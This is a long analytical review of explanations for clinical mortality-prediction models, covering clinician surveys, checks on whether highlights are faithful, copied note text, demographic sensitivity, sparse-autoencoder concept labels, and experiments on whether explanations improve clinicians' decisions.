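In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang asked 32 US clinicians what they thought of explanations for a model that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes. About 78% were nurses or nurse practitioners, and only three were doctors. The researchers recruited them through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each saw examples of four kinds of explanation in random order:

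- **LIME** colored words in orange or blue according to the outcome they favored.
- **Attention highlights** used a single color for the 30% of words with the largest attention weights.
- **Similar patients** were the three closest matches from the training data.
- **Written reasons** came from GPT-4, which listed three reasons for the outcome and three against it.

Fifteen participants put written reasons first, 12 put LIME first, and none put attention highlights first. Participants found the written reasons the easiest to understand and the most reasonable. Eighteen agreed that the written reasons increased confidence, and 12 agreed that LIME did.

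Fourteen participants said that the words LIME highlighted matched their own thinking, and one praised it for highlighting "intubated" and "unresponsive". Two wanted it to stop highlighting the same words repeatedly, which fits the medical student's habit of marking a condition only once. Another participant said, "Highlight saves time and we need that," but preferred the written reasons when there was time to read them.

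Most complaints were about the attention method. Twenty-one participants said its highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several objected to the highlighting of words like "of" and "with". Hou and Wang had already screened the examples to exclude obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, so clinicians using an unscreened system would presumably see worse highlights.

Participants didn't prefer the explanations that drew most on the risk model. The most popular explanation came from GPT-4, which had no access to the model. Nobody ranked attention highlights first, though they were the only kind taken from inside it. Coming from inside the model doesn't make highlights faithful, but participants had no way of judging faithfulness. One liked seeing "cardiac" and "received CPR" highlighted "because my brain thinks those are important too", which describes plausibility well.

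Many more participants said that seeing similar patients increased their trust than said so about LIME or attention. But that trust may have come from the design of the explanation, because the software searched only among patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If the model predicted death, all three patients shown had died, even if the most similar patient in the data had survived. The display would therefore have looked just as supportive when the prediction was wrong.

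Hou and Wang didn't test clinicians' decisions, so their survey can't show whether any explanation helped clinicians notice when the model was wrong. The model was right for 87.9% of test patients. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 89.6%, but would never have identified a death.

Preferences also depend on the alternatives. Brown and colleagues compared attributions with if-then rules and with descriptions of what would have to change to lower the risk. Attributions received the highest ratings for trust and understanding, but the study didn't include written reasons. Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important measurements. In Hou and Wang's survey, clinicians generally preferred more information, so the right number of highlights may depend on the display. Brown and colleagues caution that self-reported trust and understanding may not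 match objective measures.

### When two explanations conflict

Attribution methods often disagree with each other. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about how much this mattered to them. The tool used in the interviews predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead from structured records, including vital signs, rather than from notes. For each of two patients, participants saw the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm highest, while the second left it out of its top three. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

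The conflict didn't greatly concern participants as long as the alert was accurate. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding the cause is the staff's job. A senior doctor pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion. Twelve of the 14 participants linked trust to whether the tool's output matched their own thinking.

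This attitude is reasonable for an alert that sends someone to the bedside, where an examination will soon show whether there is a problem. It works less well for a 34% risk of death, which no examination can confirm. Rahman and colleagues also showed only correct predictions. On a real unit, clinicians don't know whether a prediction is accurate, and they need the explanation to help them judge. If two methods give conflicting reasons, at least one may misrepresent how the model reached its estimate, and clinicians can't tell which by choosing the more familiar reason.

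### Trust in AICare

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a working system called AICare with 16 participants in China, mainly doctors and nurses. AICare uses structured records to predict either death within a year for dialysis patients or preterm birth. It displays the patient's risk over time, a list of measurements with attention-based importance scores, and a summary written by a language model. Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five without it.

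Participants rated AICare's usefulness at 80 out of 100 and their trust in it at 5.2 out of 7. Their average confidence in their own assessments rose from 3.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant increase. The researchers compared accuracy for only eight participants. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, which could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell from 73% to 60% among the three junior clinicians in that group, but three people are also too few to support a conclusion. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that AICare increased clinicians' confidence than that it improved their accuracy.

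In interviews, clinicians described how they decided whether to trust AICare. One doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said its emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking". A chief physician lost trust when the system prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge. Another objected when the written summary flagged "digestive system disease" although the record showed a zero for it.

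Zhu and colleagues conclude that plausibility determines trust. They don't report testing whether the importance scores were faithful, so each of these reactions could have been right or wrong. The chief physician had found a fault if the model really did depend too heavily on cystatin C, but she may have rejected a sound prediction if the score was misleading. The doctor who reconsidered sodium may have learned something about dialysis patients, or only about a quirk of the attention weights. In the third case, the prediction model may have used the absence of digestive disease correctly, and the language model may have described it badly.

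Clinicians don't always want an explanation of the model. According to the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, participants in two studies wanted to understand the output, not how the model worked. GPT-4's reasons fit this because they describe what is wrong with the patient. A developer could put such a summary under a heading like "Main problems in this record" and show tested attributions separately under "What changed the estimate". Clinicians would then get the prose they prefer without mistaking it for the model's reasons.

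## How a sensible-looking highlight can mislead

Clinicians tend to trust highlights that match their own reasoning, so they are unlikely to question one that marks real signs of serious illness. Such a highlight may still describe a different model from the one that made the prediction, or leave out most of what determined the estimate. It may also accurately show what the model used but be poor evidence about the patient. Fairly simple checks will often reveal these problems.

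### Google's marks came from other models

Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, used the complete records, including notes, of 216,221 stays at two US academic medical centers. At 24 hours after admission, Google's model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.95 at one center and 0.93 at the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for an early warning score.

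The case study concerns a woman with metastatic breast cancer, malignant pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs caused by the cancer) and empyema (infected fluid in the same space). The model estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, while the early warning score put it at 9.3%. She died ten days after admission. Her record contained 175,639 data points, from which the display highlighted the effusions and empyema in the notes, her antibiotics, and nursing records of a high risk of pressure ulcers. It also highlighted "pleurx", the trade name of a small chest tube.

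Few clinicians would object to any of these marks, but they came from models that the researchers had trained separately on each type of data, such as notes or nursing flowsheets. Rajkomar and colleagues explain that this is a common way to handle redundant information, such as medication orders that are also mentioned in notes. A model trained on all the data could get the information about an antibiotic from the order and not use the note, so nothing in the note would be highlighted. A model trained only on notes has to use the mention in the note.

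This makes the display fuller, but the marks show what a notes-only model would use, not how much the notes contributed to the 19.9%. The early warning score relied mainly on albumin, blood urea nitrogen, pulse and white cell count. If the full model had also relied mainly on these, the highlighted note would have looked identical. Bakumenko and colleagues also trained separate models, but their system calculates its final estimate from those models' outputs, so the marks explain a known part of that estimate.

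To check a display like Google's, a developer can delete the highlighted findings from the whole record, including any copies in the medication orders, and rerun the model that produced the estimate. If the estimate barely changes from 19.9%, the highlights describe some other model. The case study doesn't include this test. The patient's death doesn't validate the highlights, because it is consistent with any set of highlights.

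Another check is to compute the highlights for an untrained copy of the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. If the untrained copy also highlights "empyema", the highlight doesn't depend on anything the model learned about empyema.

Developers can also test the explanation method on a model whose workings they know. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* did this with a regression model for insurance claims and reports that Shapley estimates were far from the true explanation. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect match that Naylor and colleagues found on admission notes. The results may differ partly because the claims study treated the regression's coefficients as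 the true explanation, and coefficients aren't contributions to a single patient's prediction.

### Reassuring words beside a high estimate

Marks on a note can't show the influence of data outside the note. In Bakumenko and colleagues' test set, 34 patients had vital signs that indicated high risk and notes that indicated low risk. Their final estimates averaged 36.5%, more than three times the overall death rate. Highlights in these patients' notes would explain the notes model's low estimate, so a clinician could see mostly reassuring phrases beside an alarming number. The opposite conflict, with high-risk notes and low-risk vital signs, was more common. Final estimates for those patients averaged 30.6%, and the marked phrases would make them look sicker than their final estimates implied.

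Bakumenko and colleagues' full display prevents this misunderstanding by showing each model's own estimate. For a model that mixes notes and measurements internally, a developer could replace the patient's vital signs with typical values and rerun it. A large change in the model's estimate would mean the highlighted note leaves out much of the explanation.

Highlights also don't show how words work together. Suppose a note contains "febrile" and "neutropenic" (short of the white cells that fight infection), and the model estimates a 0.40 risk of death. Here are two invented models that would both give this estimate:

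| Model | Both words | Either word alone | Neither word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.15 for each word | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Raises the risk only if both words appear | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each word has a Shapley value of 0.15 in both models, so the highlights are the same. If the fever turns out to be a faulty thermometer reading, the clinician should lower the estimate to 0.25 with one model and to 0.10 with the other, but she can't tell which from the highlights. Deleting each word separately and then both together would show the difference, because in the second model deleting both words lowers the estimate no further than deleting one.

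### When the model repeats the team's opinion

In Bakumenko and colleagues' system, phrases such as "poor prognosis" raised the estimated risk of death. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) found that mentions of palliative care had the same effect in a model that predicts death within 30 days of leaving the hospital. Highlighting these phrases may accurately show what influenced each model, but it can mislead because the information came from clinicians' own judgments about the patient.

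A doctor who writes "poor prognosis" in a note can raise the model's estimate of the patient's risk of death. If she then treats that estimate as a second opinion, she counts her own judgment twice. In the invented nursing note, deleting "family meeting" lowered the estimate from 34% to 29%. The 29% is more useful to the consultant who arranged the meeting, because it doesn't reflect the mention of a meeting they already knew about.

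Predictions like these can also look better than they are. When a team stops life-prolonging treatment, that decision makes death more likely, and a model that predicted the death is then scored as correct.

The same highlight can help someone who hasn't read the note. A doctor covering the unit at night, or a palliative care team screening several hundred inpatients, may be glad to find a colleague's assessment quickly. They would use the assessment better if the display labeled it as one and named its author.

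The person who signed a note may not have written the highlighted text. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient progress notes in which only 18% of the text was newly written, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. "Poor prognosis" in three consecutive notes may therefore be one doctor's view from the first night, copied into the next two notes.

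Hospitals can often check whether a highlighted phrase was copied, because many record systems log which templates and earlier notes went into each new note. Cahoon and colleagues' software, TRACE, matches those sources against the finished note to find the reused passages. They use it to shorten records for language models, but a display could use the same matches to label highlighted phrases as copied. MIMIC-III has no such logs, so TRACE can only look for repeated text there.

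A developer can measure how much a model depends on staff opinion by removing statements about prognosis, treatment limits and family meetings from every note in the test set and rerunning the model. If it then predicts no better than a model using vital signs alone, the notes were mostly contributing the team's conclusions. For a single patient, the display could show the estimate with and without those statements.

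### Treatments as signs of severity

Google's display highlighted antibiotics and a chest tube. Doctors give these treatments to seriously ill people, so a model can use them as signs of illness. The highlights don't mean that the patient would have been safer without the treatments. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes.

Deletion tests can't catch this mistake. If the highlight is faithful, deleting "antibiotics" from the note will lower the model's estimate of the patient's risk of death, just as the display implies. But the lower estimate is for a patient whose record doesn't mention antibiotics, and it doesn't predict what would happen if doctors stopped giving them to this patient, which might well kill her.

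How useful it is to highlight antibiotics depends on the reader, as it does with opinions about prognosis. The doctor who ordered them already knows how sick the patient seemed, but a doctor meeting the patient for the first time can use a list of current treatments as a quick, rough guide to severity.

The link a model learns between a treatment and the risk of death can also go out of date. If a unit starts giving antibiotics earlier, to patients who are less ill, a model trained on older records may overestimate their risk, while its highlights look as sensible as before. Comparing predicted and observed deaths among treated patients, before and after the change, would reveal the problem. Finding out whether the treatment itself helps or harms requires a clinical trial, or a study designed to separate the treatment's effect from the severity of the illness.

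### Changing the patient's description

Some words in a note describe the patient's age, gender or ethnicity. Age is a real risk factor for death, while the influence of gender or ethnicity can reflect biology, unequal care or accidents of the data. van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, measured how much such wording affects the predicted risk of death in hospital. They made several versions of each of 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III, changing only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity, including every pronoun when they changed gender. They ran three language models on all the versions and averaged the predicted risks.

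| Wording in the note | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| White | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
| African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
| Hispanic | 33.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 33.0% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

All three models gave transgender patients the lowest risk. The training data contained only seven such patients, and van Aken and colleagues think the models learned to associate them with low risk because they were relatively young. An older transgender patient could therefore get an estimate that is too low. Mentioning any ethnicity also lowered the estimate in every model. That may have more to do with which patients' notes mention ethnicity than with ethnicity itself, though the study didn't test this.

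Most of these shifts are small, and the largest, between male and transgender patients in CORe, is 1.6 percentage points. The models differ from each other far more. PubMedBERT's average of 33% is about three times the usual death rate in such data, even though it had the highest AUROC of the three (0.843). An average can also hide larger effects on individual patients. If a word raised the estimate by five points for half of the patients and lowered it by five for the rest, the average wouldn't change.

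BioBERT's mortality estimates hardly changed with age until the note described the patient as over 90. CORe's estimates rose with age but also copied many of the random peaks and dips in the training data. The models also predicted some diagnoses differently for patients aged 73 and 74, apparently because they had learned about each number separately, without learning that 74 follows 73. A highlight on "73-year-old" would look reasonable in any of these models, so it wouldn't alert a clinician to these problems.

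van Aken and colleagues conclude that the best-performing model was especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity. That holds for their other task, predicting diagnoses, where mentioning that a patient was African American made PubMedBERT more likely to predict hypertension and drug abuse. For mortality, CORe's averages moved more than PubMedBERT's.

Highlights would probably miss all of this. An effect of one or two points would fall below most cutoffs for coloring, and a patient's gender is spread over dozens of pronouns that each get a tiny attribution. Rewriting every mention together, as van Aken and colleagues did, captures the whole effect. One weakness of this method is that the rest of the note stays the same, so a patient rewritten as a man may still have a hysterectomy in his history. The researchers also argue that judging which effects are acceptable takes medical knowledge, because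 removing age from a mortality model would make it worse.

### Labeling concepts inside the model

Rewriting notes tests only the words somebody thought to change. In work from August 2026, Mu and Chen instead look inside the model for everything it represents, then remove what has nothing to do with the patient's health, such as line breaks and section headings.

Mu and Chen use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's hidden states. Any one number in a hidden state may reflect many unrelated things. The autoencoder learns to rewrite each hidden state as a much longer list, here usually 8,192 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the original. Only 64 of these numbers can be active for any token. Because so few are active at once, each tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as cancer or a semicolon, which Mu and Chen call a concept.

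The method, called CAST, then works as follows:

1. For each concept, a language model reads the ten passages that activate it most strongly, describes what they share, and judges whether it is related to mortality. It does this three times.
2. If all three runs classify the concept as an artifact of formatting or de-identification, and as unrelated to mortality, it goes on a list A.
3. While training the risk model, the software subtracts the listed concepts from every hidden state:

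$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in A} z_{t,j}\, d_j$$

Here h_t is the hidden state of token t, z_{t,j} measures how active concept j is for that token, and d_j is the pattern of numbers that concept j contributes. The later layers then have to learn to predict death without those patterns.

The task was to predict death within 30 days of discharge from 49,832 MIMIC-IV discharge notes. CAST raised the AUROC in five of the eight main comparisons with ordinary training and lowered it in three. Its largest gain was from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artifacts from the text brought the same model to 0.855, but didn't work as well for other models. CAST also improved risk calibration in most comparisons, but the best version still had an average gap of 13 percentage points between predicted and observed risk, in a test set where fewer than 4% of patients died.

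The concepts also provide a new kind of explanation, in which the software estimates how much each concept raised or lowered the prediction for a note. On 30 notes, Mu and Chen compared these estimates with the effect of removing each concept, and the rankings agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.976). This is good evidence that the estimates reflect the model. Across the test set, walking independently lowered the predicted risk most, while palliative care, metastatic disease and kidney failure raised it.

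The names are much less reliable than the scores. One concept that raised the risk is named "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, in the paper's main list. In a longer list, the language model's description of the same concept is worsening or new symptoms, and the sample passage reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, / drainage". That looks like standard discharge advice on when to call the doctor. If so, the concept responds partly to template text, which CAST is supposed to suppress, and a clinician would see it labelled as lung disease.

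The longer list also includes a concept for a "soft" abdomen, which raised the predicted risk more than palliative care did, even though a soft abdomen is a reassuring finding. Another concept is labeled as the presence or absence of major surgery, but its sample text is the section heading "major surgical or invasive procedure." One way to check a label before trusting it is to read the passages behind it, then add or delete such a passage and rerun the model. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians haven't yet validated the labels. They also warn that suppressed features may carry valid clinical information or vary with demographic traits, so they recommend expert review and separate tests for different groups of patients.

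### The argument against explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that no check of this kind rescues explanations as a guide to individual patients. Two later papers summarize their position: Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, and McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

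1. A clinician looks at the explanation of a prediction to decide whether to trust it for this patient.
2. For that, the explanation has to describe how the model handled this patient.
3. There is currently no reliable computational way to tell whether it does, or whether it only reflects how the model works in general.
4. The clinician therefore has to judge by intuition whether the explanation is sensible, and that intuition is unwarranted.
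5. So explanations may be useful for studying a model as a whole, but not for deciding about one patient.

Cinà and colleagues think the argument expects too much of an explanation. Clinicians routinely weigh uncertain and conflicting evidence, such as a CT scan that suggests infection and blood tests that don't, and an explanation would be one more piece. The comparison is fair up to a point, but doctors know roughly how often CT scans and blood tests are wrong, and hardly anyone has measured how often highlights on mortality predictions mislead.

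If "worsening" is highlighted and the model can be rerun, a developer can change the word to "no worsening" in that patient's note and see whether the estimate and the highlight change. The claim that nobody can tell whether an explanation is specific to the patient therefore seems too strong for such a model. It is much more convincing for a clinician at the bedside, who usually sees a fixed display and cannot edit the note.

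Cinà and colleagues reply that relying on intuition to interpret a highlight is mainly a problem for images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so when a kidney is highlighted on a scan, the viewer can't know whether the model recognized the kidney or something else in the same place. Glucose and body mass index have clear meanings, which may be enough for a clinician to consider whether the output is sensible.

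A model doesn't necessarily use a word in a note the way a reader would understand it. "Soft" raised the predicted risk of death in Mu and Chen's model, and "melena" lowered it in ISeeU2 when the nurse had written "wo melena" (without melena). A reader who sees a familiar word highlighted will tend to assume that the model used it for the familiar reason.

McCradden and colleagues add that some errors are easier to spot than others. If a model diagnoses a collapsed lung and the display highlights the shoulder, the mistake is obvious. If a model predicts suicide and the explanation shown is "history of suicidality", nobody can verify that this history matters for the patient's present state. Predicting mortality is more like the second case. Even in imaging, where errors are easier to see, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* found that all seven methods it tested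 located abnormalities significantly worse than a human benchmark. Some of the highlights that missed could still be faithful to the models, though, if the models were using other parts of the image.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the sharp division between single cases and the model as a whole. A clinician who reports an odd explanation may be the first to notice a fault that affects many patients. This is a good reason to show highlights, but it applies only to faults that look odd, and nobody would have reported the marks on "empyema" because they looked sensible.

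Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations computed after the fact against the complaint that they only approximate the model. They argue that medicine already relies on human experts' explanations, which often don't match how the experts reached their judgments. They also cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to changes in the input. This ability is useful even if the explanation is only approximately right, and a clinician needs it when she knows that one highlighted phrase is out of date.

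The comparison with human experts is weaker, because a clinician can ask a colleague a follow-up question and has often seen that colleague be right or wrong before. She can't question a highlight or judge it by its record, unless the display lets her delete a phrase and see the new mortality estimate. Being able to do so would answer much of Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, because it tests the model on that patient and doesn't depend on whether the highlights look sensible.

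Another response is to avoid approximate explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes explanations that merely persuade from models simple enough to show how they work. Cinà and colleagues note that simple models aren't always less accurate, and in Naylor and colleagues' mortality study a logistic regression performed almost as well as a large language model. The regression gives each word's exact contribution, so a clinician would know which words raised the estimate. Those words would still include "poor prognosis" and the antibiotics, and she would have to decide whether they told her anything new.

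## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Clinicians can like highlighting even if it doesn't improve their decisions. To tell whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it, and very few have done this with highlighted notes. Most of the experiments involve diagnostic tasks, such as reading skin photographs or X-rays.

### More agreement is not better judgment

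Imagine an experiment in which each case has two possible answers and the researchers know which one is correct. A clinician is right if she agrees with a correct model or disagrees with a wrong one. If the model is correct in a share p of cases, the clinicians' accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times A_{\text{right}} + (1-p) \times (1 - A_{\text{wrong}})$$

where A_right and A_wrong are how often they agree with the model when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose that adding highlights has this effect:

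| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the model is right | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement when the model is wrong | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the model is right in 80% of cases | 68% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the model is right in 40% of cases | 64% | 60% |

The highlights look like a success with the better model and a failure with the worse one, although the clinicians behave the same way in both. They simply agree 20 points more often with everything, which pays off whenever the model is right more than half the time. The gap between their agreement with good and bad advice is 30 points either way, so by this measure they are no better at telling the two apart. A banner reading "This model is usually right" might have worked just as well. (An odds ratio would be more flattering, rising from 3.5 to 6, so researchers should choose their measure before they see the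 data.)

Agreement rates also count clinicians who would have given the same answer without the advice. If clinicians answer once before seeing the advice, researchers can count only the cases where that first answer differed from the model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two such rates from an earlier framework. Among clinicians who were wrong at first when the model was right, relative AI reliance is the share who switched to its answer. Among those who were right at first when the model was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share who kept their own answer. Ideally both rates would be 100%. Blind deference would make the first high and the second close to zero.

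### When the advice is a 20% risk

These measures require a correct answer for each case, but a patient's outcome doesn't show whether a predicted 20% risk of death was correct. Some patients die even though the estimate was right, and their deaths can't be distinguished from those of patients whose risk the model underestimated.

Judging estimates by individual patients' outcomes would also reward exaggeration. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower scores are better. If a patient with a true risk of 20% dies, an estimate of 40% scores 0.36 and the correct estimate scores 0.64. Across many such patients, the correct estimate has the better average score, 0.16 compared with 0.20. Even for an error this large, a study would need about 125 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

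Researchers can compare clinicians' answers with a reference estimate instead of waiting for outcomes. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) did this with 51 US oncologists in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. The oncologists read three invented cases of advanced lung cancer and estimated how many months each patient would live. They then saw a survival estimate from a hypothetical algorithm, without an explanation, and answered again. An answer counted as accurate if it was within 33% of the survival time from a prognostic index, which the researchers had adjusted for newer treatments.

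The oncologists' accuracy was 54.9% at first and rose by 20.9 percentage points after they saw the algorithm's estimate. Estimates in months raised it by 27.4 points. Telling the oncologists only how a patient's prognosis compared with those of their other patients made no clear difference (2.0 points).

The study's design almost guaranteed that the oncologists' survival estimates would improve, because the algorithm's estimates in months were ranges centered on the same index survival used to judge accuracy. For a patient with an index survival of 21 months, the algorithm gave 18 to 24 months, and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. An oncologist could therefore give an accurate answer by copying the algorithm's estimate. Because the algorithm never gave bad advice, the study couldn't detect overreliance. The oncologists' recommendations for palliative care and advance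 care planning hardly changed, possibly because guidelines already support both early in advanced lung cancer, whatever the exact prognosis.

The other way to avoid the problem is to plant an error in the advice, so that researchers know in advance in which cases clinicians should overrule it.

### Experiments with highlighted text

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see a mortality estimate with or without a highlighted note. Hou and Wang surveyed opinions, and Feng and colleagues tested highlighted sentences with one physician. Three other studies tested highlighted text on different tasks.

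In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinicians labeled medical terms in clinical notes. Some of them worked with passages that software had already marked, to which the researchers added errors that two text-extraction programs had actually made. The paper's subtitle describes the result as "Domain Experts Mediate Model Errors but Take Less Initiative". If this carries over to mortality displays, a clinician may dismiss an obviously wrong highlight but stop looking for what the software left unmarked. With only three to five people in each group, the study suggests this risk but is too small to measure it reliably.

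*CARE* (2026) highlights important omissions and false statements in summaries written by language models. Three clinicians covered 79.0% of the omitted content with its help, up from 50.4% without it. Most of that gain seems to have come from the software's flags, since the share the clinicians found themselves rose by only 9.9 points, which could be due to chance. All three clinicians co-authored the paper.

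Chanda and colleagues' experiment is larger and includes wrong advice, but its highlights were in reference texts instead of patients' notes. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. To save reading time, a language model had highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage without being shown CORA's answer.

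The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so they didn't automatically accept CORA's answers. But both rates depended heavily on whether a physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
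| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined which passages counted as supportive. A physician who already found CORA's wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The study also had no comparison group without citations or highlights, so it can't show what either contributed.

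The result is still a concern for mortality displays. Chanda and colleagues warn about passages that are about the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. A seriously ill patient's note is full of such passages, because almost any true sign of illness seems to support a high mortality estimate.

### Biased models with honest heat maps

The largest experiment with planted errors used chest X-rays. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw some predictions from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half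 also saw heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect or reduced the damage moderately, but they didn't eliminate it.

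That is disappointing because the heat maps for biased models openly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An explanation should help most when it accurately exposes a model's fault. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, which may have been one obstacle. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that images may be a poor way to show what a model is doing and that text might work better. A highlighted "pt" is easier to recognize as irrelevant than a colored patch on a rib, but it is unknown whether a busy clinician would then discount the mortality estimate.

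Evidence from written explanations isn't encouraging either. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested simulated advice on 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. Some of them saw feature-based explanations, which are closer to highlighted words than heat maps are. When the advice was wrong, clinicians made less accurate choices with these explanations than in the baseline condition. They also rated wrong recommendations as less helpful, so bad advice can do harm even when clinicians notice a problem with it.

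### What the *Nature Medicine* study found about physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays for diagnosing skin disease from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether moles were melanoma. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The table gives the changes in the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

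| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The laypeople behaved much like the clinicians in the invented experiment. Every type of explanation increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, and written explanations did so most. Written explanations led to better decisions overall than a bare prediction because the AI was usually right. By these figures, a bare prediction would have been better if the model had been right less than about 58% of the time.

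In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease themselves. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the published version, the physicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". The preprint shows the same order, with written explanations helping least. But the 8.1-point gap between predictions alone and written explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), so it is safer to conclude that explanations didn't improve physicians' accuracy than that they reduced it.

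Both university articles also describe physicians as resilient to the AI's mistakes, because wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. The difficulty of the task may partly explain this. Physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so few of their answers could go from right to wrong, and a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change. Better evidence that experience protects physicians is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

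### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the other three groups saw advice from GPT-4. One of these groups saw a largely unexplained answer, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

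Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 only partly support this conclusion.

| | Plain answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
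|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

The figures for five diagnoses refer to the first one on the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning resisted wrong diagnoses far better than those who saw five possible diagnoses, but no better than those who saw the answer alone. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right, which would be surprising if they were using the reasoning to check the answer.

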